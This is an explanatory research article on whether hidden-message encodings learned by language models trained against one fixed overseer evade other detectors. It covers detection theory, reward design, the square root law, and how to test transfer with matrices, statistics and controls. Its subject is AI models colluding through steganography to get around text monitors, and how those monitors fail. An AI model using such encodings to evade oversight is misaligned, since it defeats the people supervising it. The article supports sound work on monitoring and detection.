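# Whether hidden-message encodings learned against one detector evade other detectors

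## Senders, receivers and a fixed overseer

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an onlooker does not know the message exists. Cryptography makes a message unreadable but does not hide the fact that someone is sending one. People have hidden messages in images, audio and video, and large language models now make it convenient to hide them in fluent prose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 methods of detecting them.

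AI safety researchers worry that models might hide messages from the people supervising them. Much oversight consists of reading what models write, so two models that could exchange information unnoticed would get around it. Researchers have therefore trained models to pass hidden information while a fixed program penalises any text that looks suspicious. Models do learn to do this, but it is less clear whether they learn a general ability to communicate unseen or only a way around the one program they trained against.

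### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture comes from Gustavus Simmons's "prisoners' problem," published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents, and the warden allows this only if he can read everything. He also hopes to deceive them with a forged message, so they insist on being able to authenticate what they receive. Within these rules, the prisoners try to hide a second channel in the messages he reads.

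Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traced the idea to arms control, in systems for verifying a nuclear test ban. The host of a communication channel in such a system has to make sure that the messages contain only the agreed data. He called the hidden channel "subliminal" because the host cannot detect it even though it is in the open. He also argued that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel would be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. No such argument exists for an encoding that a model learns in training, and the only evidence that it is hard to detect is its success against a particular reader.

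Later accounts mostly drop the forgery but keep the warden's reading of messages. In Yan and colleagues' version, the warden inspects every message and, if anything seems unusual, blocks the exchange and punishes the prisoners. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies these roles to language models. The sender is the model that writes the message, and the receiver is the model that recovers the hidden information, or payload. The two share an encoding, which is a convention for how the message carries the payload. Cover text is ordinary text with no payload. A detector replaces the warden, and it can be any procedure that scores a message for signs of a payload.

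These roles do not require training. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) prompts models to act as sender, receiver and inspector, and the inspector rejects messages that break the concealment rule. With training, the sender and receiver learn from the inspector's verdicts. A detector whose score enters the training reward is called an overseer, and in the experiments discussed here the overseer stays fixed throughout.

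### The training loop

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely. One round goes roughly as follows. The sender gets an ordinary task, such as a question to answer, together with a payload. It writes a message. The receiver tries to recover the payload from that message, and the overseer, which has no access to the payload, gives the text a suspicion score. A formula combines the two results into a reward, the training algorithm updates the sender (and in some designs the receiver), and the next round begins. In schematic form:

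**reward = payload recovery − λ × suspicion score**

Payload recovery might be the share of the payload that the receiver gets right. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for suspicion. If λ is very small, the sender can be blatant with little penalty. If it is very large, the sender may do best by writing cover text with no payload.

Experiments vary the schematic formula. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, trained the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as overseer, which scored each answer from 1 to 10. In their runs on hidden messages, they multiplied the reward for accurate recovery by a factor based on this score, rather than subtracting a penalty as the schematic formula does. A score of 1 left the reward intact, a score of 4 cut it to 70%, and a score of 10 cut it to 10%. A sender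 that transmits nothing therefore gains nothing from looking innocent. A well-formed answer also earned a small separate bonus. The receiver was an ordinary decoding program when the researchers supplied the encoding, and a fresh copy of the model when the model had designed its own.

### A low score and undetectability

Whichever formula the researchers choose, the overseer's score is the only part of the reward that concerns concealment. Classical undetectability is a much stronger condition. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, messages that carry a payload must be statistically indistinguishable from cover text, so any detector that uses only the text would do no better than chance. A message can get a low score from one overseer without meeting this condition, and another detector might flag it immediately.

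A blind spot is a difference between payload-carrying text and cover text that a given detector misses. Schulz and colleagues found several when they validated their overseer, because some of the encodings they planned to use scored about the same as ordinary answers before any training. They note that a monitor with a description of the encoding could have decoded the payload directly. By their account, a low score means that the text does not look out of place to a strong reader who knows nothing about the encoding.

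Training on such a score is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarizes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers often cannot score what they actually want, so they train on a proxy. The proxy and the true objective tend to rise together early in training, but later the model reaches unusual outputs on which they diverge. Here the proxy is a low suspicion score from one overseer, and the true objective is being hard for any overseer to detect, which a colluding pair would need but no developer wants. After training, a low score also gives the supervisor weaker evidence that a message is clean, because training has selected messages for scoring low.

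Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in a wide range of simulated environments, where optimising an imperfect proxy past some critical point often lowered performance on the true objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, as a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Similarly, a sender that trains against a single overseer has, in effect, a sample of one detector.

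Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a related limit on what longer training can achieve. Their proxy reward is fitted to M pairwise comparisons between responses, and K measures how far training may move the model from its starting point. The attainable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, more optimisation does not increase true reward and can reduce it. Their setting has no hidden messages, so the analogy is loose, but further rounds against the same overseer likewise bring no direct information about any other detector.

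None of this shows what a trained sender has learned. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect the proxy and the objective to diverge eventually, but it doesn't predict when. A sender might defeat the overseer well before then, through changes that would also defeat other detectors.

### Measuring detection

A detector scores each message, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a message is flagged. The detection rate is the share of payload-carrying messages that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean messages that are flagged. Suppose a detector scores five payload-carrying messages at 10, 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five clean ones at 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

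| Flag scores of at least | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random payload-carrying message above a random clean one. The example has 25 such pairs, and the payload-carrying message scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

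A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be of little use at the threshold someone needs. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested a defence that rewrites messages to destroy payloads. Rewriting every message prevented full recovery of 103 out of 104 payloads under one type of encoding. When a detector set to limit false alarms chose which messages to rewrite, the defence stopped only one. With a more sensitive threshold, it gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 clean responses. They also point out that the value of an alarm depends on how common payloads are. If one message in a thousand carries a payload, the rates in the middle row of the table above imply about 250 false alarms for each true one. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Schulz and colleagues, for example, count a message as covert if it scores 3 or less, a cutoff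 that flagged at most 6% of their benign texts.

### Two hypotheses

Suppose the overseer's AUROC falls from 0.8 to 0.5 during training, which means the sender has learned to evade it. Suppose also that a held-out detector, used only for testing, scored 0.8 against the untrained sender.

The general-skill hypothesis is that training teaches the sender to communicate covertly in general. Its messages become more like cover text in ways that matter to many kinds of detector, so the held-out detector's score also falls towards 0.5. Here, "transfer" means a fall of this sort caused by training against the overseer. Transfer is plausible because suspicious text often has features that many detectors would pick up, such as odd phrasing or material that serves no purpose, and removing them to evade one detector should help evade the others.

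On the blind-spot hypothesis, the sender has moved the payload into differences that this overseer does not detect. A held-out detector that uses another kind of evidence would then stay near 0.8, or might improve if the payload is now more conspicuous to it. The argument for this hypothesis is that the receiver needs messages that vary with the payload, and the reward does not penalize variation that the overseer misses, even if another detector could easily catch it.

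If the blind-spot hypothesis holds, a developer can keep a different kind of detector out of training and still trust it to a degree. If training instead produces a general skill at hiding messages, that detector offers much less protection. Separately, there are theoretical limits on what any text detector can detect.

Evasion may transfer only partially. The held-out detector might end at 0.65. Or the encodings might evade detectors that use the same language model as the overseer, or that are prompted with a similar question, but not a statistical test based on word frequencies. An "unseen detector" can be anything from a reworded prompt to a wholly different method, and a result for a reworded prompt may be almost no evidence about a different method.

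### Other kinds of generalisation

Some findings described as generalisation concern new payloads or topics rather than new detectors. A trained sender and receiver may handle payloads that were absent from their training. In *Generating steganographic images via adversarial training*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained neural networks to hide data in pictures, and used random payloads so that the networks could not tie what they learned to particular messages. A trained pair may also handle new topics. Schulz and colleagues regularly tested their sender on questions absent from its training, but with the same overseer, GPT-5-mini. Good results in those tests show that the encoding works on new material, but leave open how well it would work against another detector.

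An encoding can fail with most receivers and still work for the pair that uses it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave three models the same 158 payload-carrying texts. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had written 153 of them, recovered 157 payloads, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. Such payloads could be extracted with instructions. On a related set of 72 texts, Claude went from 5 recoveries to 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. These results don't show whether a detector would flag the texts, because a detector can notice an anomaly without decoding the payload. Transfer also doesn't show whether a payload would survive paraphrasing, which Yan and colleagues class as robustness, separate from security against detection.

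In the final kind of contest, one side keeps adapting after the other has moved. Dimgba and Williams ran a modest version over four rounds, in which the detector stayed fixed and the sender could switch among ready-made encodings after each failure. Hayes and Danezis let both sides learn. Their sender minimised a weighted sum of visible change to the picture, the receiver's errors, and its own failure to fool a detector training alongside it. That detector ended up no better than chance, an outcome Hayes and Danezis call easy by design. They then trained fresh detectors on thousands of labelled pictures from the finished sender, and these told payload-carrying pictures from clean ones with 79% to 95% accuracy. The labelled examples gave the new detectors an advantage that a warden would seldom have. Even so, the result shows that a detector's failure inside the loop can be a poor guide to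 how well a detector trained after the sender has stopped learning will perform.

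## What detection theory implies about one detector and all detectors

Detection theory models message hiding with two probability distributions over messages. A sender with no payload draws from the cover distribution, P_C, and a sender with a payload to pass on draws from P_S. A detector sees a message and guesses which distribution it came from. The distance between the distributions limits how well any detector can do, but a particular detector may fall far short of that limit.

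### Cachin's definition and bound

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the distance with relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, use his definition:

**D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]**

The sum runs over all possible messages x, and D is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin called a system perfectly secure if D is zero, and ε-secure if D is below a small number ε. Anwar and colleagues put P_S first, which generally gives a different number, although both versions are zero in the same cases.

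Cachin then connected D to the errors that a detector makes. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the miss rate, which is the share of payload-carrying messages that the detector fails to flag. Every detector that sees only the text obeys

**a log₂ [a / (1 − b)] + (1 − a) log₂ [(1 − a) / b] ≤ D**

*IDC Lecture 15*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sketches the short proof. The left side is also a relative entropy, between the detector's verdicts on clean messages and its verdicts on payload-carrying ones. The detector produces each verdict by processing a message, and processing can't increase relative entropy. For a detector that never raises a false alarm, a is zero and the bound reduces to b ≥ 2^(−D). If D is 1 bit, such a detector misses at least half of the payload-carrying messages.

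When D is zero, the left side must also be zero, so the detection rate equals the false-positive rate. Every text-only detector then flags payload-carrying messages exactly as often as clean ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that this includes human readers.

Evading one detector does not show that D is small, because a detector's error rates give a lower bound on D but no upper bound. If an overseer has a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%, D must be at least 0.53 bits. If its detection rate then falls to 10%, the same as its false-positive rate, the lower bound drops to zero, which holds for any two distributions.

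*Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023) charts how well successive detectors found messages hidden in images by a single algorithm, HILL, with the payload fixed at 0.4 bits per pixel. Detection improved from 2011 to 2016 as researchers designed richer sets of image features, and again in 2017 and 2018 with neural networks. HILL's success against the earlier detectors was therefore partly due to their weaknesses.

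### The best achievable advantage

Total variation distance (TV) is easier to interpret as a success rate than relative entropy. It is half the sum, over all messages x, of the absolute difference between P_C(x) and P_S(x), and it lies between 0 and 1.

*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard result that the best possible detector's error rates satisfy a + b = 1 − TV. Its detection rate therefore exceeds its false-positive rate by exactly TV. This difference is the detector's advantage, and no text-only detector can have a larger one. If half of all messages carry payloads, the best achievable accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is 70% when TV is 0.4 and 50% when TV is zero.

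A small D guarantees a small TV. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of D/2, with D measured in nats rather than bits. A sender that actually reduced D would therefore gain protection against all text-only detectors.

El-Arsh and colleagues argue that a sender who doesn't know the detector's strategy should plan for the best possible detector. They calculated that a sender facing that detector could hide at most far less data than published methods hide. They explain the gap by noting that practical detectors may not yet be optimal. A sender in the training loop has no incentive to plan for the best possible detector, because only one overseer's score counts.

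### An example with two features

Suppose a message can have two measurable features, which occur independently in cover text, each in 10% of messages. Before training, adding a payload raises the first feature's rate to 50% and leaves the second's at 10%.

The overseer flags every message that has the first feature. Its detection rate is 50% and its false-positive rate is 10%, so its advantage is 0.4. TV is also 0.4, because the second feature is equally common in both kinds of text. The overseer is thus the best possible detector of this sender. The relative entropy is

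**D = 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits**

Training now penalises the first feature, and the sender moves its payload to the second. The first feature falls to 10% of payload-carrying messages and the second rises to 50%. The overseer flags 10% of these messages, which is its false-positive rate, so it does no better than chance. A held-out detector of the second feature was useless before training and now flags 50%. The two features have swapped roles, so TV is still 0.4 and D is still about 0.53 bits. The messages are as detectable as before, but only by a detector that checks the second feature.

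| Detector flags a message with | False-positive rate | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first feature (overseer) | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| The second feature | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| A noisy reading of the first feature | 12.5% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| Either feature | 19% | 55% | 55% |

### Why evasion transfers to some detectors

The noisy detector in the table measures the first feature imperfectly, flagging 80% of the messages that have the feature and 5% of those that don't. It played no part in training, yet its detection rate falls from 42.5% to 12.5%, which is again its false-positive rate. The evasion transfers completely, even though the sender has learned nothing about hiding in general. The two detectors are correlated because they respond to the same feature, so removing that feature defeats both.

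A researcher who tested ten such detectors would see ten evasions, but these would be little better evidence than one, because all ten detectors depend on the feature that training removed. The detector that flags either feature has a higher false-positive rate than the others, but its detection rate doesn't change, because it still catches the payload in its new location.

Two detectors can also agree before training without sharing a weakness. Suppose the untrained sender's payload had raised both features to 50%. Detectors of the first and second features would then tend to agree on a mix of clean messages and messages with payloads, because both respond to payloads. The sender could still drop the first feature and keep the second, and only the first detector would fail. Agreement on clean messages is a better sign of a shared weakness, because no payload is there to produce it. It isn't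 conclusive, though, because training may remove one feature and keep the other even if the two often occur together in ordinary prose.

If evasion transfers because the detectors are correlated, it should weaken as the held-out detector relies on evidence less like the overseer's. If it transfers because of a general skill at evasion, it would work even against quite different detectors.

### Security against every efficient detector

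Cachin's bound applies to detectors with unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proposed a weaker condition, under which detection may be possible in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

In the 2009 journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford set this up as a game. The warden knows the cover distribution, the hiding method and the history of messages, and chooses the payloads. The only things the warden doesn't know are a secret key and whether the messages carry payloads. The warden's advantage is the difference between the probability of answering "payload" when there is one and the probability of giving that answer when there isn't. The insecurity of the system is the largest advantage any warden can achieve within set limits on computing time and on the number and size of the payloads requested.

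They prove that this kind of security is possible if and only if the sender can draw samples from the cover distribution and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most cryptographers believe they do.

This standard is far stricter than an overseer's score. Insecurity is a maximum over all wardens within the limits, and the overseer is only one of them, so insecurity can be high even when the overseer detects nothing. The training loop also doesn't require the sender and receiver to share a key. Without a shared key, a warden who knows the encoding can decode a message, check for the payload it chose and win the game almost every time.

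### Perfect security is possible

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that parties can hide a payload without leaving a trace in any cover distribution they know exactly, so a general ability to communicate unseen can exist under that condition.

Their result relies on couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution of two random quantities that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged. Here the quantities are the encrypted payload and the message. A given payload makes some messages more likely than others, which lets the receiver recover the payload. Averaged over all payloads, the messages follow the cover distribution exactly, so a detector without the key has no statistical difference to detect. The researchers proved that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. The perfectly secure encodings that convey the most information come from minimum entropy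 couplings, in which the two quantities together have as little randomness as possible.

They tested the approach with the early language model GPT-2 and with models that generate speech and images. Its measured divergence was zero to within numerical precision. Three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger, and the new approach generally sent more information per step than they did.

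Others have since found more such methods. Yan and colleagues compare six provably secure schemes for language models and find that four leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step. However, *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the minimum-entropy-coupling scheme makes some errors in recovering payloads and needs heavy computation for a vocabulary of realistic size. Yan and colleagues still consider it an open challenge to keep the distribution unchanged and recover payloads without error while using little computation.

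The general-skill hypothesis therefore describes something possible. Language models also suit it well, because a model can sample from its own output distribution, whereas nobody has an exact distribution for photographs. But researchers designed these schemes to achieve zero divergence and gave them a shared key, so their existence is little evidence about whether training against an overseer would produce anything similar.

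### Whether one detector's reward leads to a general skill

In the two-feature example, a perfectly secure sender and one that has moved its payload to the second feature both show the first feature in 10% of their messages, so the overseer gives them the same average score. If their receivers also recover the same amount of the payload, the two senders earn the same reward. Training then does not favor the perfectly secure sender, and the outcome depends on which sender is easier to reach from the starting point.

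Exploiting a blind spot in the overseer looks easier than achieving perfect security, because the sender needs only one usable difference that the overseer misses, rather than a match to the cover distribution in every feature and every combination of features. This is an informal argument from the number of solutions of each kind, and it doesn't prove which kind reinforcement learning will find. For example, habits from a model's earlier training might make general caution easier to learn than a specific trick.

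The reward can even push a sender away from the cover distribution. A suspicion penalty keeps falling as the text looks more innocent, so the sender in the example does best if the first feature never appears. Ordinary text has that feature 10% of the time, so its absence is a new difference that alone gives a TV of 0.1. The formula that Schulz and colleagues used has this general form, since it gives the highest reward to the lowest suspicion score, whatever scores ordinary answers receive. An objective designed for undetectability would instead reward matching the scores of ordinary text.

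However, training against a better overseer might teach the sender to evade detectors more generally. The overseer in the example is easy to evade because it measures only one of two features. A capable language model that reads for anything odd responds to word choice, relevance, tone, coherence and much else, so the sender can't easily hide a payload in any of them. If the overseer registers nearly every difference large enough to be useful, the sender may be able to pass only by writing text close to the cover distribution. Suppose the overseer's advantage were always within 0.05 of TV. A sender that pushed this advantage to zero would have to bring TV down to 0.05 or less, and no text-only detector could then do much better than chance.

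Anwar and colleagues prove a result that seems to support this. Giving a detector more decision rules to choose from never lowers its best achievable performance, which reaches the limit set by TV when every possible rule is available. But the best rule depends on the sender. A fixed overseer applies the same rule throughout training, so the argument holds only if that rule is nearly optimal against every sender that training might produce. The overseer in the example was exactly optimal at the start of training and useless at the end. Its accuracy before training, which a developer would normally measure, did not predict this failure.

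Adding more checks helps less than one might expect. Suppose two overseers verify that each of two features stays at 10%. If the features always appeared together in payload-carrying text, each could still appear at the right frequency and pass. The total variation distance (TV) between payload-carrying text and cover text would be 0.18, because the features usually appear separately in cover text. Real text has an enormous number of features and far more combinations of them.

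A broad overseer should still cause more transfer than a narrow one, since it overlaps with more of the detectors someone might hold out. Theory doesn't determine how broad an overseer must be before its blind spots are too small to carry a useful payload. That depends on the overseer, the sender and how much information the sender needs to pass, and only experiments can answer the question.

### Pooling many messages

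The calculations so far concern a single message. Two models that communicate regularly send many messages, and small differences add up. If n messages are independent and each contributes a relative entropy of D, the total is n × D.

Suppose a feature appears in 10% of cover texts and 12% of payload-carrying ones. D is then about 0.003 bits, and the best detector classifies a single message correctly 51% of the time. In 1,000 messages, the feature would appear about 100 times for a clean sender and 120 times for a sender with payloads. A detector with a threshold of 110 makes each kind of error roughly 15% of the time. In 10,000 messages, the expected counts are 1,000 and 1,200, and a detector with a threshold of 1,100 makes each kind of error about once in a thousand batches or less.

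To stay hidden as n grows, a sender must shrink D per message roughly in proportion to 1/n. For small shifts, D is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. For example, raising the feature from 10% to 14% instead of 12% doubles the shift but makes D nearly four times as large. The shift per message must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If the payload in each message is proportional to the shift, the total payload over n messages can grow only as √n, so a sender with four times as many messages can safely hide only twice as much. Researchers call this the square root law.

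Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* found this limit for batches of objects, and also found that in many situations the sender does better not to spread the payload over all of them. According to Barni and colleagues, an imperfect sender must therefore keep to the square root rate or be detected with near certainty.

The law isn't universal. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt," because some models of steganography allow the payload to grow in proportion to n. Perfect security is the clearest exception, since each message has a D of zero and the total stays zero however many are sent. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin derived positive capacities for such systems, so the payload need not shrink as a share of the cover.

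For a trained sender, the more important limit is the warden's. According to *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025), a warden typically trains a detector on single objects, applies it to the whole batch and combines the scores. The combined score has the same blind spots as the original detector. After training in the two-feature example, the overseer flags 10% of messages whether or not they carry payloads, so a thousand of its verdicts are no more informative than one. Pooling quickly improves the detector of the second feature. If it examines messages in batches of ten and flags a batch when at least three messages have the feature, it catches about 95% of payload-carrying batches and wrongly flags about 7% of clean ones.

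Pooling also changes what counts as a successful evasion. If training reduces a held-out detector's advantage from 0.4 to 0.02, the detector becomes nearly useless on single messages, but it could still expose a sender over several thousand. Experiments with machine-written text, discussed below, have measured such gains from pooling.

### What the theory assumes

In Cachin's model, everyone knows the cover distribution exactly, and Hopper and colleagues likewise give the warden full access to it. In practice, the distribution is usually uncertain. Barni and colleagues write that nobody ever knows the statistical model of digital media perfectly, so every practical scheme is imperfect. A language model's weights give the probability of each next word, but only for a particular prompt and settings, and a warden may not have the weights. Even a scheme that matches a model's output exactly is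 secure only where that output counts as normal. If the warden expects human prose, the text might stand out whether or not it carries a payload. Dimgba and Williams describe security as relative to the cover distribution and to what the observer can do.

Uncertainty about the cover distribution makes it harder for the sender to match it exactly, but it also makes detection harder, especially when the detector pools messages. Suppose honest senders writing about some specialised topic use the feature from the last example in 12% of their messages, while the warden's reference texts put the normal rate at 10%. With 10,000 messages from each, the pooled detector would flag nearly all of these honest senders. A large batch reveals small differences whatever their cause, so the warden needs a very accurate reference to attribute them to a payload. Anwar and colleagues consider such a reference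 out of reach for the written reasoning of language models, because collecting examples of clean reasoning requires already being able to tell which examples are clean.

The theory also assumes that the observer sees only the text. When D is zero, the text contains no evidence of a payload, but a receiver that uses the payload may behave differently. An observer who watches the receiver's later decisions can therefore have evidence that Cachin's bound doesn't cover.

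## How to test for transfer and read the result

The basic test for transfer is to train a sender against one detector and then run its messages past other, held-out detectors. The result can be misleading, because a held-out detector's detection rate can fall for reasons unrelated to the detector used in training, or stay the same because it was already too low to fall.

### The transfer matrix

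The results fit in a grid with a row for each overseer used in training and a column for each detector used in testing, including the overseers. Each cell holds the detection rates before and after training. The diagonal cells, where each overseer tests the sender that trained against it, show whether the sender learned to evade its own overseer. The other cells show whether the evasion transferred to detectors held out of that row's training. An overseer from one row counts as held out in every other row.

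Every rate in the grid has to be measured at the same false-positive rate, say 5%. The researcher runs each detector on a large set of clean messages and picks the cutoff that 5% of them exceed. If a detector gives whole-number scores, there may be no such cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 10, one cutoff might flag 3% of clean messages and the next 9%. The researcher can then flag every message that passes the stricter cutoff and a random third of those that pass only the looser one, which gives 5%.

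Each row needs its own training runs, so testing a single overseer takes far fewer runs, but it can mislead. In the two-feature example above, training against the detector of the first feature left the detector of either feature at 55%, which is no transfer. The reverse experiment would probably show a great deal of transfer, because a sender would have to reduce the first feature too to evade the broader detector, and the narrow detector would then lose most of its power. Transfer between two detectors can therefore depend on which one is used in training. Large falls along a whole row suggest that training against that overseer produces broad evasion. If the falls down a whole column are small, senders trained against other detectors probably rarely evade that one.

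### The transfer ratio

A simple way to summarize a cell is to compare its fall with the fall on the diagonal:

**transfer ratio = fall in the held-out detector's rate / fall in the overseer's rate**

A ratio of 1 means the held-out detector lost as many percentage points as the overseer, and 0 means it lost none. The ratio is negative if the held-out detector improved.

The following numbers are invented. They show one row of a matrix, written vertically, with a false-positive rate of 5% throughout. The last column uses each detector's advantage, defined here as its detection rate minus the 5% false-positive rate.

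| Detector | Before | After | Fall (points) | Transfer ratio | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 80% | 6% | 74 | – | 99% |
| Same family as the overseer | 75% | 20% | 55 | 0.74 | 79% |
| Different family | 70% | 66% | 4 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Weak detector | 12% | 8% | 4 | 0.05 | 57% |

The detectors in the bottom two rows have the same ratio, but the results mean different things. The different-family detector's detection rate fell by 4 points, when it could have fallen by 65 before reaching the chance level of 5%. It still catches about two thirds of the messages, so the sender has learned almost nothing that helps against it. The weak detector's rate could have fallen by only 7 points, and it fell by more than half of that. Even if it had fallen to chance level, the ratio would have been only 0.09. A low ratio from a weak detector is therefore not evidence that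 evasion failed to transfer.

The share of advantage lost corrects for this, but for a weak detector it's a fraction of a very small number, so a few messages can change it a lot. It seems better to count a detector as a test only if it had a decent detection rate before training. A similar problem arises if the overseer's detection rate barely falls. When it drops from 15% to 10%, a four-point fall in another detector's rate gives a ratio of 0.8, although the sender has hardly learned to evade anything. Publishing the before and after rates next to the ratio lets readers spot both problems.

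### How many messages and how many runs

A four-point fall is small enough to be noise. For two independent sets of n messages, a standard approximation gives the number needed in each set:

**n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after training. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). For a fall from 70% to 66%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4344 / 0.0016, or roughly 2,100 messages each before and after training. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes a calculation of this kind in a software library for comparing language models.

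With 100 messages in each set, the same observed fall of 4 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 17 points. The transfer ratio could then be anything from slightly negative to 0.23. An experiment of that size would easily detect the same-family detector's 55-point fall, but it couldn't distinguish no transfer from a moderate amount. To claim that evasion didn't transfer, a researcher needs an interval whose upper end is small, not just a non-significant difference.

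Pairing reduces the number of messages needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends testing two models on the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. Here, the sender would get the same prompts and payloads before and after training. If a detector's verdicts on the two versions correlated at 0.5, about 1,070 pairs would be enough. Reusing one prompt for many messages increases the number needed, because messages that answer the same question resemble one another. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. At that ratio, 2,100 messages give about as much precision as 230 independent ones.

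All these figures describe one trained sender. A second run with a different random seed might produce a different encoding, and testing more messages from the first run provides no information about it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed spread over 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. This check overturned five conclusions they had already written down. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning, treats a two-point gain from a single seed as indefensible, though it accepts single seeds for quantities such as processing speed. Neither work concerns hidden messages, but a transfer test also compares the products of training runs.

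Suppose, in another invented case, that five seeds produce falls of 4, −3, 9, 1 and 9 points on a held-out detector. The average fall is 4 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to 10.5, even if each run's fall is known exactly. The individual results are also worth publishing because, under the blind-spot hypothesis, different runs may find different blind spots. If a detector holds up in four runs and collapses in the fifth, the average is misleading.

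A full matrix involves many comparisons, and some can look significant by chance. If five detectors each serve as overseer, there are 20 cells off the diagonal, and at the 5% level about one of them would look significant even if nothing transferred. Chandrahas includes corrections for this. Under one of them, Holm's method, the smallest of 20 p-values would have to be below 0.0025 to count as significant. In the four-round test by Dimgba and Williams, the sender delivered more bits when it could switch to another kind of encoding, but none of their 27 comparisons for that measure was significant after correction. The gain over a sender that never adapted came from six or seven of the 48 original answers.

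### Controls

A large, repeatable fall in detection establishes transfer only if training against the overseer caused it. Each control in the table checks for a different alternative cause.

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| An encoding trained without an overseer | Changes that would have happened anyway |
| Clean text from the same model | A shift in the sender's ordinary style |
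| Equal payload size and recovery | A sender that simply communicates less |
| Several seeds | An unusual training run |
| Detectors at graded distances from the overseer | Near-copies of the overseer passing as independent tests |
| No shared training data | A detector's familiarity with particular texts |

### Encodings that differ before any training

Dimgba and Williams provide the clearest case for the first control. They took 104 clean answers from two language models and made three payload-carrying versions of each, using three different encodings. One was a control encoding that a simple scanner always catches. They then scored all 416 texts with a single detector. Its main part combined 17 measurements, most of them based on the probabilities two other language models assigned to the text, and they tested it on topics absent from its training.

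| Encoding | AUROC | Flagged at about 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| High-capacity | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Low-capacity | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Control | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |

Nobody had trained a sender against this detector. Its overall detection rate is 50%, but the rate ranges from 1% to 100% depending only on the encoding.

A sender might begin with the high-capacity encoding and drift to the low-capacity one while training against some other overseer. This detector's detection rate would then fall from 49% to 1%, the same as its false-positive rate, which looks like complete transfer. It is transfer if the overseer's penalty caused the change, although the sender may only have moved to an encoding that was already inconspicuous. But the change might have had another cause, such as the receiver making fewer mistakes with the new encoding.

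A second training run with the suspicion penalty set to zero can separate these explanations. If a held-out detector catches 70% of messages at the start, 40% after training without an overseer and 38% after training with one, the overseer accounts for 2 points of the 32-point drop. When the sender has to invent its encoding, the sender trained without an overseer is also a more sensible baseline than the untrained sender, whose messages convey almost nothing and so give a detector little to find.

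The low-capacity encoding poses the opposite problem. The detector already does no better than chance at the 1% threshold, so a test there couldn't reveal transfer. The detector's AUROC of 0.725 shows that its scores still carry some information. At the more sensitive threshold described earlier, which flagged about a third of the clean answers, the rewriting destroyed 72 of the 104 payloads. Researchers should therefore report AUROC alongside detection rates and choose a threshold at which the detector's performance could still drop. They should choose it before seeing the training results, so that they can't pick whichever threshold gives the more striking result.

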